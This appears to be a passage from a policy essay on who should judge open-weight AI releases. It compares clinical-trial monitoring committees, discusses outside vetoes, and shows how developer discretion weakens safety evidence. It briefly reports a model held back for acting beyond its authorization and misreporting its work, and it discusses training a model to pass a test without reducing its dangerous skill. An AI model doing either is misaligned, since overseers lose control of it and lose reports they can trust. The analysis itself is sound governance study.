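Usually only the monitoring committee and an independent statistician see interim results during the trial. Each meeting has an open session, where the sponsor can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data, and a closed session for the committee and the statistician. Afterwards, the committee may tell the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with these infections, in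 which the steering committee learns whether to continue but not the interim results.

Keeping a trial's results from its sponsor protects the trial when outside events call for a change of plan. If another study reports a new side effect, a sponsor that hasn't seen its own results can amend the trial without anyone suspecting that it is trying to rescue a failing drug.

An AI developer can't stay equally ignorant of the results, because it has to watch for misuse to protect people and needs to know quickly if its model turns out to be dangerous. The FDA allows a similar exception in trials where severe side effects are likely, because the sponsor may need to follow the safety data closely. The developer can still let its adjudicator see the results at the same time as it does, so that it can't choose which ones to pass on.

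Some trials also have a separate endpoint committee, which decides whether a reported event, such as a suspected heart attack, meets the trial's definition of one. Its members typically don't know which treatment the patient received. A developer could copy this by having outside reviewers classify suspected misuse without seeing the model's test scores. A reviewer who knows the model has passed every other test may be reluctant to confirm a case that would halt the release.

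### Advice and who must follow it

A data monitoring committee gives advice, and the sponsor decides whether to follow it. Published protocols differ in how precisely they specify when the committee should advise stopping. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* describes a trial of treatments for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen. The trial stops after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if that group's rate of major complications is at least 20 per cent higher than the control group's.

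*The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, which studied blood-thinning drugs after a brain haemorrhage, left more to its committee's judgment. The members would advise a change if they saw "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that was also likely to influence how doctors treat patients. The protocol suggested a difference of at least three standard errors as a guide but said nobody could specify the standard precisely. Ellenberg (2012) notes in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* that people have argued for decades over how much evidence is definitive, without agreeing.

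Even a precise boundary doesn't bind the committee. The FDA expects the committee to use its own judgement when, for example, a drug's results have crossed the boundary for benefit but new safety concerns are emerging. The Women's Health Initiative committee used its judgement in 2002, when it waited for two more months of data after the breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm.

A committee also needs a rule for resolving its own disagreements. The programme's estrogen-alone trial ended before any result had crossed a boundary. The committee's members could not agree on whether to continue, so the decision passed to the institute funding the trial.

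A sponsor can also reject clear advice. In the bowel cancer trial, the steering committee makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee whenever it doesn't follow the monitoring committee's advice. *Exploring the role and function of trial steering committees* reports an expert panel's suggestion that when a monitoring committee recommends stopping, the steering committee should ask whether the recommendation was unanimous, and its independent members should see the results themselves.

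In March 2021 AstraZeneca and its monitoring committee disagreed in public over how the company had described its results. On 22 March the company announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective in a US trial. Early the next day the US infectious diseases institute, NIAID, disclosed that the committee believed the company had used outdated information, which might have given an incomplete picture (Gale, 2021). In a letter obtained by the *New York Times*, the committee put the figure nearer 69 to 74 per cent (ContagionLive, *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data*, 2021). On 25 March the company revised its figure to 76 per cent (Paton and Cortez, *AstraZeneca revises vaccine efficacy down to 76%*, 2021).

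The corrected figure was still above the committee's range, but the public had it within three days because the committee had seen the newer data and a government institute was willing to publicise the committee's concerns. An adjudicator of a weight release might have no such institute to turn to, so it needs the right to correct the developer's account itself.

Drug companies also have a strong reason to listen to their committees. A company that ignores its committee's advice still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over. An AI developer usually needs nobody's approval to publish weights, so it can reject its adjudicator's advice and release them the same day. A purely advisory adjudicator therefore has much less power over a weight release than an advisory committee has over a drug trial.

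### Four candidates for a weight release

A developer could let its own safety committee, testers it hires or a government institute decide whether the criteria are met. Alternatively, a law could require an outside audit. The table compares the usual powers of each.

| Adjudicator | What it can see | Can it block publication? | Who pays | May it publish its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety committee | Potentially everything | Only if the company's leadership lets it | The developer | With the company's permission |
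| Contracted testers | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the contract says so | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute (CAISI, AISI) | Any published model, and unpublished ones by agreement | Not by itself | Taxpayers | Yes, subject to secrecy and any agreement with the developer |
| Statutory auditor | Whatever the law requires the developer to show | Only if the law requires its approval | Usually the developer | Whatever the law allows or requires |

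**The developer's own safety committee** is the quickest option and has the best access to the model, its training and any tests that went badly. It can also notice when a team has run a test five times and reported only the best result. But its members depend on the company for their salaries, often own its shares, and answer to executives who may want to release the weights. The company can also revoke any veto it gives the committee.

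Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI had no external oversight when it decided to release gpt-oss. Outside reviewers had improved OpenAI's tests, but they judged only the method, and OpenAI alone decided whether the results justified release.

**Contracted testers** have specialist skills that a developer may lack and less of a stake in the release. Their access varies greatly, and those who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't run the developer's main test, adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Such access makes a leak more likely, so the auditors may have to work on the developer's computers.

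Testers who want to be hired again have a reason not to be too critical. A developer can reduce this pressure by paying a fixed fee in advance and promising in the contract that the testers may publish their conclusions. It can't remove the pressure, because very few organisations can do this work and they have few possible clients.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company on behalf of an outside organisation, could combine an employee's access with some of an outsider's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could discover an unfavourable test that the developer had left out of its report. But access alone doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish the finding or stop a release, and someone who works alongside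 a team for months may come to share its outlook.

**Government institutes** don't depend on developers' fees, and they may have access to classified information about threats. Neither CAISI in the US nor AISI in the UK appears to have a general legal power to stop a developer from publishing weights. Governments can still influence releases informally. For example, OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

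Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment of the model 22 days later and released its findings on 17 July. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models it used for comparison, but that the model appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. These findings could help people decide whether to use GLM-5.2, but they came too late to affect its release.

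**Statutory auditors** would audit developers under a law that made audits compulsory. The law could guarantee access and publication, which a contracted tester has to negotiate. NTIA's 2024 *Recommendations* favours independent or government audits of certain closed models, whose abilities often indicate what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA also wants the government to define which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and to publish the results as far as possible.

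An auditor can block a release only if the law requires the developer to get a favourable opinion on that particular decision. An audit requirement alone doesn't give the auditor this power, because the auditor may only have to check that the developer followed its own safety framework, which may not cover publishing weights.

Six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted outside auditors in a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so any authority for an auditor to stop a release would have to come from the company or a law.

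### The dispute over a binding veto

Supporters of an outside veto point out that developers have a commercial interest in publishing. Özcan and colleagues complain that the public has to take developers' word that their releases are safe. A veto could let an outsider prevent an irreversible mistake, when its best option might otherwise be to publish a criticism after the weights are available.

A veto would also make a decision to publish more credible. If an outsider could have stopped the release and chose not to, critics would have less reason to suspect that the developer had ignored bad results.

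Opponents' first objection is delay. If an adjudicator took as long as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and started only at week 12, the hypothetical developer would lose about three weeks, as would researchers and defenders. The adjudicator can avoid much of this delay by studying the first round of tests from week 1, so that it needs to examine only new evidence at week 12. Releases would still queue if the adjudicator had dozens to review.

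Expertise is a harder problem. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open-weight models and respond to them effectively. CAISI's later work suggests its technical capacity has improved, but deciding by a deadline whether to block a release is more demanding than testing a model already released. An adjudicator without enough specialists might approve whatever the developer submitted, or refuse whatever it didn't understand. Its approval would then be worse than having no veto, because it would give the public false confidence.

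A government veto also carries a political risk. Özcan and colleagues observe that the US government sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable. Officials could therefore press an adjudicator to approve a domestic model or block a competing foreign one. They could also use the veto against a company that had criticised the government. Even an honest refusal would look suspicious if the adjudicator didn't publish its reasons.

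NTIA recommended that the government choose indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk in advance. This would make favouritism easier to detect, because officials would have to explain why two models with the same results received different treatment. NTIA also warned that restricting weights would place substantial burdens on open-weight developers, require significant evidence of risk and raise constitutional questions. It added that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement, since people can download weights published in another country.

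These objections are stronger against a broad government power to decide which models are good for society than against a narrow veto that a developer grants to a small panel for one release. The panel would decide only whether the evidence meets the developer's own conditions. It could block publication but not require it, so a captured or incompetent panel could do no more than approve a release the developer already wanted or delay one it could have made.

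A serious limitation of this narrow veto is that only developers who want one will have it. A company determined to publish will not appoint a panel that might refuse. Only a law could impose a veto on that company, and the case for such a law depends on whether a government can build enough expertise to apply it well. Voluntary panels could help answer that question by showing how often competent outsiders disagree with developers, and who turns out to be right.

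### How a panel should vote

The voting rule matters because members will sometimes disagree about borderline evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a three-person panel has a one-in-five chance of misjudging a borderline case, independently of the others. The table compares two rules for publishing the weights.

| Votes needed to publish | Chance of publishing an unacceptable model | Chance of not publishing an acceptable model |
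|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Requiring all three votes makes a false proceed far less likely, but it would stop almost half of the acceptable borderline releases. If one objection led only to a hold and a halt needed two, about 38 per cent of those releases would be held and only 10 per cent halted.

The real benefit of unanimity is probably smaller, because members who read the same misleading report are likely to make the same mistake. Choosing members with different specialties helps a little, but it helps more if all members write down their views before they discuss the case, so that the most confident person doesn't persuade the others too early.

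The panel's role also changes once the weights are public. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes a committee for a safety study of drugs already on the market. Stopping such a study would not protect patients from the drugs, so the committee's options included recommending an early report to the FDA. Similarly, a panel can't halt a release after the weights are published, but it can warn defenders and report whether the decision to publish still looks right.

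### The invented developer's charter

The hypothetical developer appoints a panel of three and publishes this charter before week 1. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Members.** The panel consists of a biosecurity specialist, a hacking specialist and a statistician. None has a financial interest in the developer or a direct competitor. The developer can't replace a member during the release unless the member resigns or acquires a conflict of interest.
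2. **Payment.** Before week 1 the developer deposits a fixed fee with a third party, which pays the members whatever they decide.
3. **Decisions.** At weeks 4, 12, 16 and 20, the panel decides whether the release rule's conditions are met. It can't change a threshold or waive a condition.
4. **Data.** The panel receives every test result when the developer does, including abandoned runs. It sees the misuse reviews and the planted attempts. An outside team with access to the weights checks the biology and hacking tests.
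5. **Suspected misuse.** Two outside reviewers classify each serious case without seeing the test scores. If they disagree, the panel decides within 48 hours.
6. **Deadlines.** The developer delivers its evidence by Monday of the decision week, and the panel answers by Friday. If either is late, the release is on hold.
7. **Votes.** If a halt condition is met, the release halts without a vote. Otherwise, two members can open the public stage at week 4, but only a unanimous panel can approve publication of the weights. Two members can halt the release at any time. Any other result is a hold, and members who object must state what evidence they lack.
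8. **Effect.** The developer may not publish the weights without the panel's written approval. It may hold or halt without asking the panel.
9. **Publication.** Before week 1 the developer names the members and discloses their interests and fee. On the day of each decision it publishes the votes, the reasons and the result for every endpoint. The panel may publish a correction without the developer's permission. Neither publishes customers' data or instructions for removing safeguards.
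10. **After release.** The panel reports on known misuse every month for six months.

One stubborn member could keep objecting until the release halts at week 20. The developer accepts this risk because outsiders will be able to read the written objections and judge whether the member was being unreasonable, and because the developer can still adopt a new rule and try again.

The charter can't physically stop the developer from publishing the weights, since the developer needs its own copy to run the hosted model. The developer can make a breach costly by including the charter in the safety framework that laws such as SB 53 require large developers to follow. A developer too small for those laws to apply can sign a contract with the panel, agreeing to forfeit a large deposit if it publishes without approval.

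## How discretion between stages weakens the evidence

The hypothetical developer gave up the freedom to publish its weights whenever it liked when it accepted the panel's veto. In return, if it publishes in week 13, even people who never read a test score learn something about the model, because they know the panel could have stopped the release.

A stage therefore produces two kinds of evidence: data, such as test scores and misuse counts, and the developer's decision to proceed. The data can be informative even if the developer was always going to proceed. Z.ai had already promised to release the weights of GLM-5.3, so the release itself provided no evidence about the model's safety, but the company's benchmark scores still measured the model's hacking skill.

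If experts see all the data and understand them as well as the developer does, they learn nothing more from the decision. But few people are in that position. A hospital's head of computer security, who has to decide how urgently to prepare for the new model, may know only that the developer looked at the evidence and proceeded.

### What a decision to proceed is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of the models that reach the decision are unsafe to publish, and that the release rule passes 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. (All the numbers in this calculation are invented.) If the developer follows the rule and proceeds, the probability that the model is unsafe is

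(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose the developer overrides half of its halts, whatever the reason for them. Unsafe models then get through 60 per cent of the time and safe ones 97.5 per cent, and the probability after a decision to proceed is 6.4 per cent. If the developer overrides every halt, it stays at 10 per cent. The same result in numbers of models, for 2,000 releases of which 200 are unsafe:

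| Halts overridden | Unsafe models published | All models published | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,750 | 2.3% |
| Half | 120 | 1,875 | 6.4% |
| All | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

The tests and thresholds are the same in all three rows. Only the developer's willingness to obey them differs.

A developer that tries to override only the false halts will weaken the evidence unless its judgement is so accurate that it would hardly need the tests. The rule halts 250 of the 2,000 models, of which 160 are unsafe and 90 are safe. If the developer allowed 45 of the safe ones to proceed, it could allow only about one of the unsafe ones before the share of unsafe models among those proceeding rose above 2.3 per cent.

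Outsiders' doubts about whether a developer will follow its rule weaken the evidence as much as actual overrides do. Someone who thinks a developer is equally likely to always obey its rule or always override it should also put the probability at 6.4 per cent after seeing it proceed. Even a developer that would never break its rule loses credibility because others can't be sure of this, so it has a selfish reason to accept a veto.

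### How discretion distorts the data

The calculation assumes that the developer runs its tests as planned and sometimes ignores the outcome. A developer with enough discretion can also change the outcome, in at least four ways. The examples use the invented developer's hacking test, in which the model is allowed to solve at most 14 of 60 tasks at week 12.

**Selective endpoints.** The model solves 20 of 60 tasks and fails the test. The developer then decides that 15 tasks were unrealistic and drops them. The model had solved 10 of those 15, so its new score is 10 of 45, or 22 per cent, which is below the original limit of 23 per cent. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but the developer would probably not have looked for unrealistic tasks if the model had passed.

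**Moved thresholds.** The developer had allowed a 10-point margin for capability its testers might miss. After seeing the results, it decides 5 points is enough, which raises the limit from 14 tasks to 17. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent, which would have passed about once in 200 attempts, now passes about once in 25.

A developer that can change the length of a stage can make its results look better. It can extend the stage to collect more test results until the score looks good, but each look raises the chance of passing by luck, as in drug trials. For misuse, the developer benefits from a shorter stage, because the number of confirmed cases can only rise and it can end the stage while the count is still zero. If a serious case comes to light once every eight weeks on average, the chance of seeing none is 37 per cent in eight weeks and 61 per cent in four.

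**Unreported tests.** Suppose the developer runs its full set of tests three times, with new questions each time, and reports only the best result. If the three results are independent, an unsafe model passes 49 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent. The probability that a published model is unsafe is then about 5 per cent, but outsiders who know of only one attempt believe it is 2.3 per cent.

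The last of these harms readers most because the published results don't reveal it. Readers can at least criticize the first two if the developer publishes its original rule.

### Measured effects in psychology and medicine

None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, blame a combination of ambiguous choices and a researcher's wish for a particular result. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that researchers disagreed widely about which responses were too fast to count. Some excluded the fastest 2.5 per cent, others anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. No cut-off was clearly wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the better result.

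To measure the damage, they simulated experiments that compared groups with no real difference between them, where an honest test would give 5 per cent false positives. They then gave the simulated researcher some common freedoms:

| Freedom | False positives | Similar choice in a weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Measure two outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% | Choose between two hacking tests |
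| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show no effect | 7.7% | Extend a stage after a bad result |
| Adjust for gender, or don't | 11.7% | Correct the score for a suspected fault in the test, or don't |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | Fine-tune three versions of the model and leave one out |
| All four together | 60.7% | All four together |

The hypothetical developer allows a false proceed rate of only 1 per cent at week 12. A stricter level helps, but at 1 per cent the four freedoms together still produced false positives 21.5 per cent of the time. That is more than 20 times the stated rate, so a developer can't make up for its discretion just by choosing a strict threshold.

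Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in this way. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference that the song could not have caused.

Simulations show what effect discretion can have, but not how large that effect has been in practice. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Investigators had registered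 all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones, by declaring the primary outcome in a public database.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on a measure of heart disease other than their main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

The study can't prove that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that newer trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes any new benefit harder to detect, and the institute was more directly involved in the later trials. Some of the later trials also began years before the registry existed, so their investigators can't have registered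 them at the start, though registration could still have limited their choices if it came before they saw the results. The evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small, and the effect of registration alone could be much smaller than the drop from 57 to 8 per cent.

Declaring an outcome in advance also does little good if nobody checks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report the outcomes they specified and explain any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines. The trial teams correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes they had specified and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

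Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that outcome switching favoured significant results in only about half the trials where researchers could tell. Still, readers of the other half had no way to know whether the switching had favoured significant results.

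Checking a trial took the team one to seven hours. Checking a release rule with four primary endpoints should take less time. The hypothetical developer's panel has already agreed to do this check before publication, when a discrepancy can still change the decision.

### Objections to fixing the rule in advance

One objection is that fixed rules miss unforeseen dangers. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced hosted model. The model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model with these faults could pass all four of the hypothetical developer's endpoints, which cover biology, hacking, misuse and detection.

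The objection is valid against rules that leave no room for judgement, but it doesn't justify giving the developer discretion both to halt a release and to proceed with one. An unforeseen danger is a reason to stop, and the panel's charter already lets two members halt the release at any time, even if their concern is unrelated to any threshold. New evidence could also make a model look safer than the tests suggest, but waiting for a new rule in that case would do little more than delay the release.

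Disclosed changes also do less damage than hidden ones. Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the switch, because there are often good reasons to make one. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and identified them as additions. A developer that discovers a new danger can likewise add an endpoint for it, provided it tells readers when and why.

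**Developers can game fixed rules.** A developer that knows its limit is 14 hacking tasks may train the model until it solves no more than 14, without making it less useful to an attacker. This risk is harder to deal with because developers sometimes should lower a score. Thinking Machines hopes that removing certain biology documents from the training data will leave a model without dangerous knowledge but otherwise unharmed. A lower score could mean that this has worked, or that the model has only become worse at one set of questions.

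New questions can help show whether a developer has removed knowledge from a model or only trained it to do badly on the test. If the outside team writes some questions after training ends, and the model does much better on those than on the original ones, the developer has probably trained for the test. Adversarial fine-tuning is another check, since knowledge that returns after a little retraining was never really removed. Neither check is perfect, and a test that developers use for years will become easier to game. But discretion doesn't solve this problem, because a developer that can choose its threshold after seeing the results can pass without gaming the test.

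**The rule matters less if the developer publishes all the data.** Readers could then apply their own thresholds and ignore the developer's decision. I find some support for this in psychology's own remedy, which is mostly disclosure — 

Simmons and colleagues propose that authors list every variable and condition, and report their results with and without any exclusions. Researchers would still choose their own methods.

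For a reversible decision, such as opening hosted access at week 4, full disclosure may be nearly as good as a fixed rule. Disclosure is much weaker for releasing the weights, because they can't be recalled if critics reanalyse the data and find a mistake. A developer also can't publish everything, because misuse records contain customers' private data and test questions lose their value once they are public. The hospital's head of security has no time to reanalyse anything, so she still has only the decision to go on. Even Simmons and colleagues don't rely on disclosure alone. Their first requirement is that researchers decide, before they begin collecting data, when they will stop.

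### Discretion in one direction

The hypothetical developer may halt for any reason but may publish only if the model meets the conditions. In the 2,000 invented releases, this one-way discretion keeps most of the evidential value of a fixed rule.

Under the rule alone, the developer publishes 40 unsafe models and 1,710 safe ones. Suppose the panel then uses its judgement to stop 10 of the unsafe models and 171 of the safe ones. The share of published models that are unsafe falls from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent. If the panel instead stopped a tenth of each group at random, the share would stay at 2.3 per cent. Discretionary halts make a decision to proceed weaker evidence of safety only if they stop a larger share of safe models than of unsafe ones.

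Discretionary halts can still do harm. In this example, the panel wrongly stops about 17 safe models for each unsafe one it catches. That is worthwhile at week 12 if, as the developer assumed, a wrongful publication is 50 times as harmful as a wrongful halt. At week 4, the developer assumed it was only three times as harmful, so the same judgement would do more harm than good. The panel should therefore need a stronger reason to halt at week 4 than at week 12.

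Discretion also makes a halt less informative. Under the rule alone, 64 per cent of halted models are unsafe, but the figure falls to 39 per cent once the panel's 181 extra halts are included. Other developers with similar models would like to know whether a halt is a warning to them. A developer that earns money from hosted access can also present a halt made for business reasons as caution, so it should have to give its reasons, although outsiders may not always be able to check them.

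Finally, a developer that expects to fail at week 12 could exploit this discretion by halting in week 11 for an unrelated reason, adopting a new rule and starting again with new questions. Abandoned attempts have to be counted because each restart gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, much as the unreported tests do.

### Two holds made by judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a closed model in the autumn of 2026. Neither case involved publishing weights, so both companies could have corrected a mistake more easily than the hypothetical developer could in week 13. Both used their discretion to stop, as one-way discretion allows. The two cases differ in what an outsider can learn from them.

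OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after testing the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Such a trade-off is hard to reduce to one number in advance, which is a fair argument for leaving halts to judgement.

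OpenAI's decision to halt a release is evidence that some results can stop it, which makes its later decisions to proceed a little more credible. How much more depends on what OpenAI gave up by halting. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The halt therefore meant skipping one update, which is easier than withholding a company's only product.

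Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but she didn't say where the bar was. So when OpenAI released GPT-6.2, outsiders couldn't tell from her statement whether the new model had met the same bar or OpenAI had lowered it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

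Some headlines confused this with a separate hold, in which Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard more capable models require. That hold resembles OpenAI's because it followed a disappointing result.

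The training delay wasn't prompted by a test result, so it can't show that a bad result would stop Anthropic. It may still make the next model safer. In the Bayesian calculation, good precautions lower the 10 per cent probability that the developer starts with, whereas a rule that stops unsafe models lowers the probability after a decision to proceed. A company can do either without the other. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Their work could reduce risk even if no one outside the company ever sees a threshold.

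Outsiders can check very little of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It also points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October. Its author, a harsh critic of Anthropic, accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators employee-like access, and they could perhaps confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they see.

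How much the delay hurt Anthropic is also disputed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the news, since index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches. If investors do reward such delays, though, a delay is weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping were expensive.

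Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Both holds show some willingness, but neither company was publicly bound to a condition for ending its hold. Each had either dropped or never made an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic could have set a condition, for example that training would begin once an outside team had tried for two weeks to steal a dummy set of weights and failed. It would still have been free to stop, and when it started again, outsiders would have learned that the theft attempt had failed.

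### The invented developer's limits on its own discretion

The hypothetical developer adds these clauses to its rule before week 1. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Register.** The developer gives the panel a dated list of every planned test, how it will score the answers, and which faults would justify excluding a task. It publishes everything on the list except the questions.
2. **Log.** It records every test it runs on the model, planned or not. The panel can compare this log with the records of the computers that ran the tests.
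3. **Exclusions.** If it excludes any tasks or accounts, it publishes the result with and without them. The less reassuring result decides.
4. **Free halts.** It may halt or hold for any reason, but must state whether the main reason is safety, security or business. If it holds, it names the condition for ending the hold on the first day.
5. **Second attempts.** The 5 per cent limit on false proceeds covers every attempt to publish the same model. If the developer abandons the release after the week 12 decision, it has used 1 per cent, and any new rule for that model has only 4 per cent left. Each attempt needs new questions.
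6. **New dangers.** If the panel halts because of a danger that the rule doesn't cover, the developer must write an endpoint for that danger before it tries again.
7. **Record.** The developer keeps a public list of every model it has considered under a release rule, with the outcome and any restarts. Over several releases, outsiders can use the list to judge how often its rules really stop anything.
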